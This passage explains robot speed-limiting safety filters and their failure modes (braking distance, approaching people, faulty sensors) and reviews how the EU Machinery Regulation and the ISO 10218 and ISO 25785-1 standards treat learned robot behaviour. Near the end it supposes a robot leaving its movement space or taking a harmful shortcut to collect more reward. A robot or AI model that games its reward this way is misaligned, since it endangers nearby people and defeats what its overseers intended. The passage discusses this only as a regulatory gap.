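The robot may approach a person at up to 2 metres a second from 2.5 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres a second from 1 metre away. If the policy commands 1.5 metres a second at 1 metre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5. A robot that always approaches at the highest permitted speed covers about 63% of the remaining distance to the 0.5-metre minimum each second, so it never quite reaches that minimum. The filter applies the same limit whatever the policy has learned, so it would stop even a robot whose reward ignored people entirely.

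The guarantee assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed at once. On a wet floor where it can slow down at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 2²/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. The filter permitted that speed with the person 2.5 metres away, so the robot hits them. The engineer can subtract the stopping distance from h, but then has to know how quickly the robot can brake.

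The person's movement matters just as much. If someone 1 metre away walks towards the robot at 1 metre a second, the rule requires it to back away at half a metre a second. If there is a wall behind the robot, no command satisfies the rule. A walking robot may have a similar problem on open ground, because it can't reverse mid-step without risking a fall.

The filter fails if its sensing is bad, even if its model of the robot is perfect. A sensor that overestimates distances by half a metre lets the robot move forward until it touches the person. The Cruise taxi's software failed to locate the woman under the car, so a filter that relied on the same software would not have detected her either. This is a good reason to give the filter its own sensor.

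Filters can also work with training. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) builds constraints into both training and deployment, and an engineer can set different limits for each.

### What current rules require

The European Union's main law for new machines is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It excludes most cars and weapons, along with machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so it does not cover many of the robots in these experiments.

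Its safety requirements include several for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data about its safety-related decisions, and those records must last a year.

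The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves as intended. For every machine, the regulation forbids changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes itself while learning.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour before sale if the system performs a safety function. But the regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". In a commentary on the regulation, Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the term covers only machines that keep learning after sale, or also those whose training ended beforehand. The walking policies of Kim's and Chane-Sane's groups were of the second kind.

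It is also debatable whether a walking policy performs a safety function. The regulation defines this as a function that carries out a protective measure and could increase a risk if it fails. A program that stops a robot near people clearly performs one. A policy that keeps a heavy humanoid from falling on someone might too, although its main purpose is to make the robot walk.

Under a 2026 amendment (Council of the European Union, 2026), machinery will no longer have to meet the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The amendment does not change the Machinery Regulation's starting date, which a Northern Ireland Assembly document about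 the change still gives as 20 January 2027.

The regulation's definitions and its requirements for control systems cover what the machine does, which an inspector can test without knowing how the manufacturer trained it. They don't mention a reward. A robot that left its movement space to collect more reward would break the rule on movement space, but one that found a harmful shortcut inside that space might not. A thorough risk assessment could lead a manufacturer to examine the reward formula, though these passages don't require this. The amendment's preamble lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the AI Act addresses, so the requirements due by 2028 may address reward hacking more directly.

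International standards are voluntary, but customers and regulators often demand them. ISO (2025) published ISO 10218-1, for industrial robots, in February 2025. Its companion, ISO 10218-2, covers complete robot installations. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots* describes both as thorough revisions of the 2011 versions. CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1* (2025) is the European edition of the first part. The standard's scope depends on where and how people use a robot, so the scope alone doesn't settle whether any detailed clauses apply to learned behaviour or rewards. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around.

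A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids and four-legged machines. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment on the text. Its published scope covers hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, but does not mention training or rewards. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and hope to publish it around May 2028. A major concern is that these robots can fall over if they lose power.

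The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would therefore not have covered the robots that hit children in a museum, a shopping mall and an amusement park. For robots outside industry, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482.
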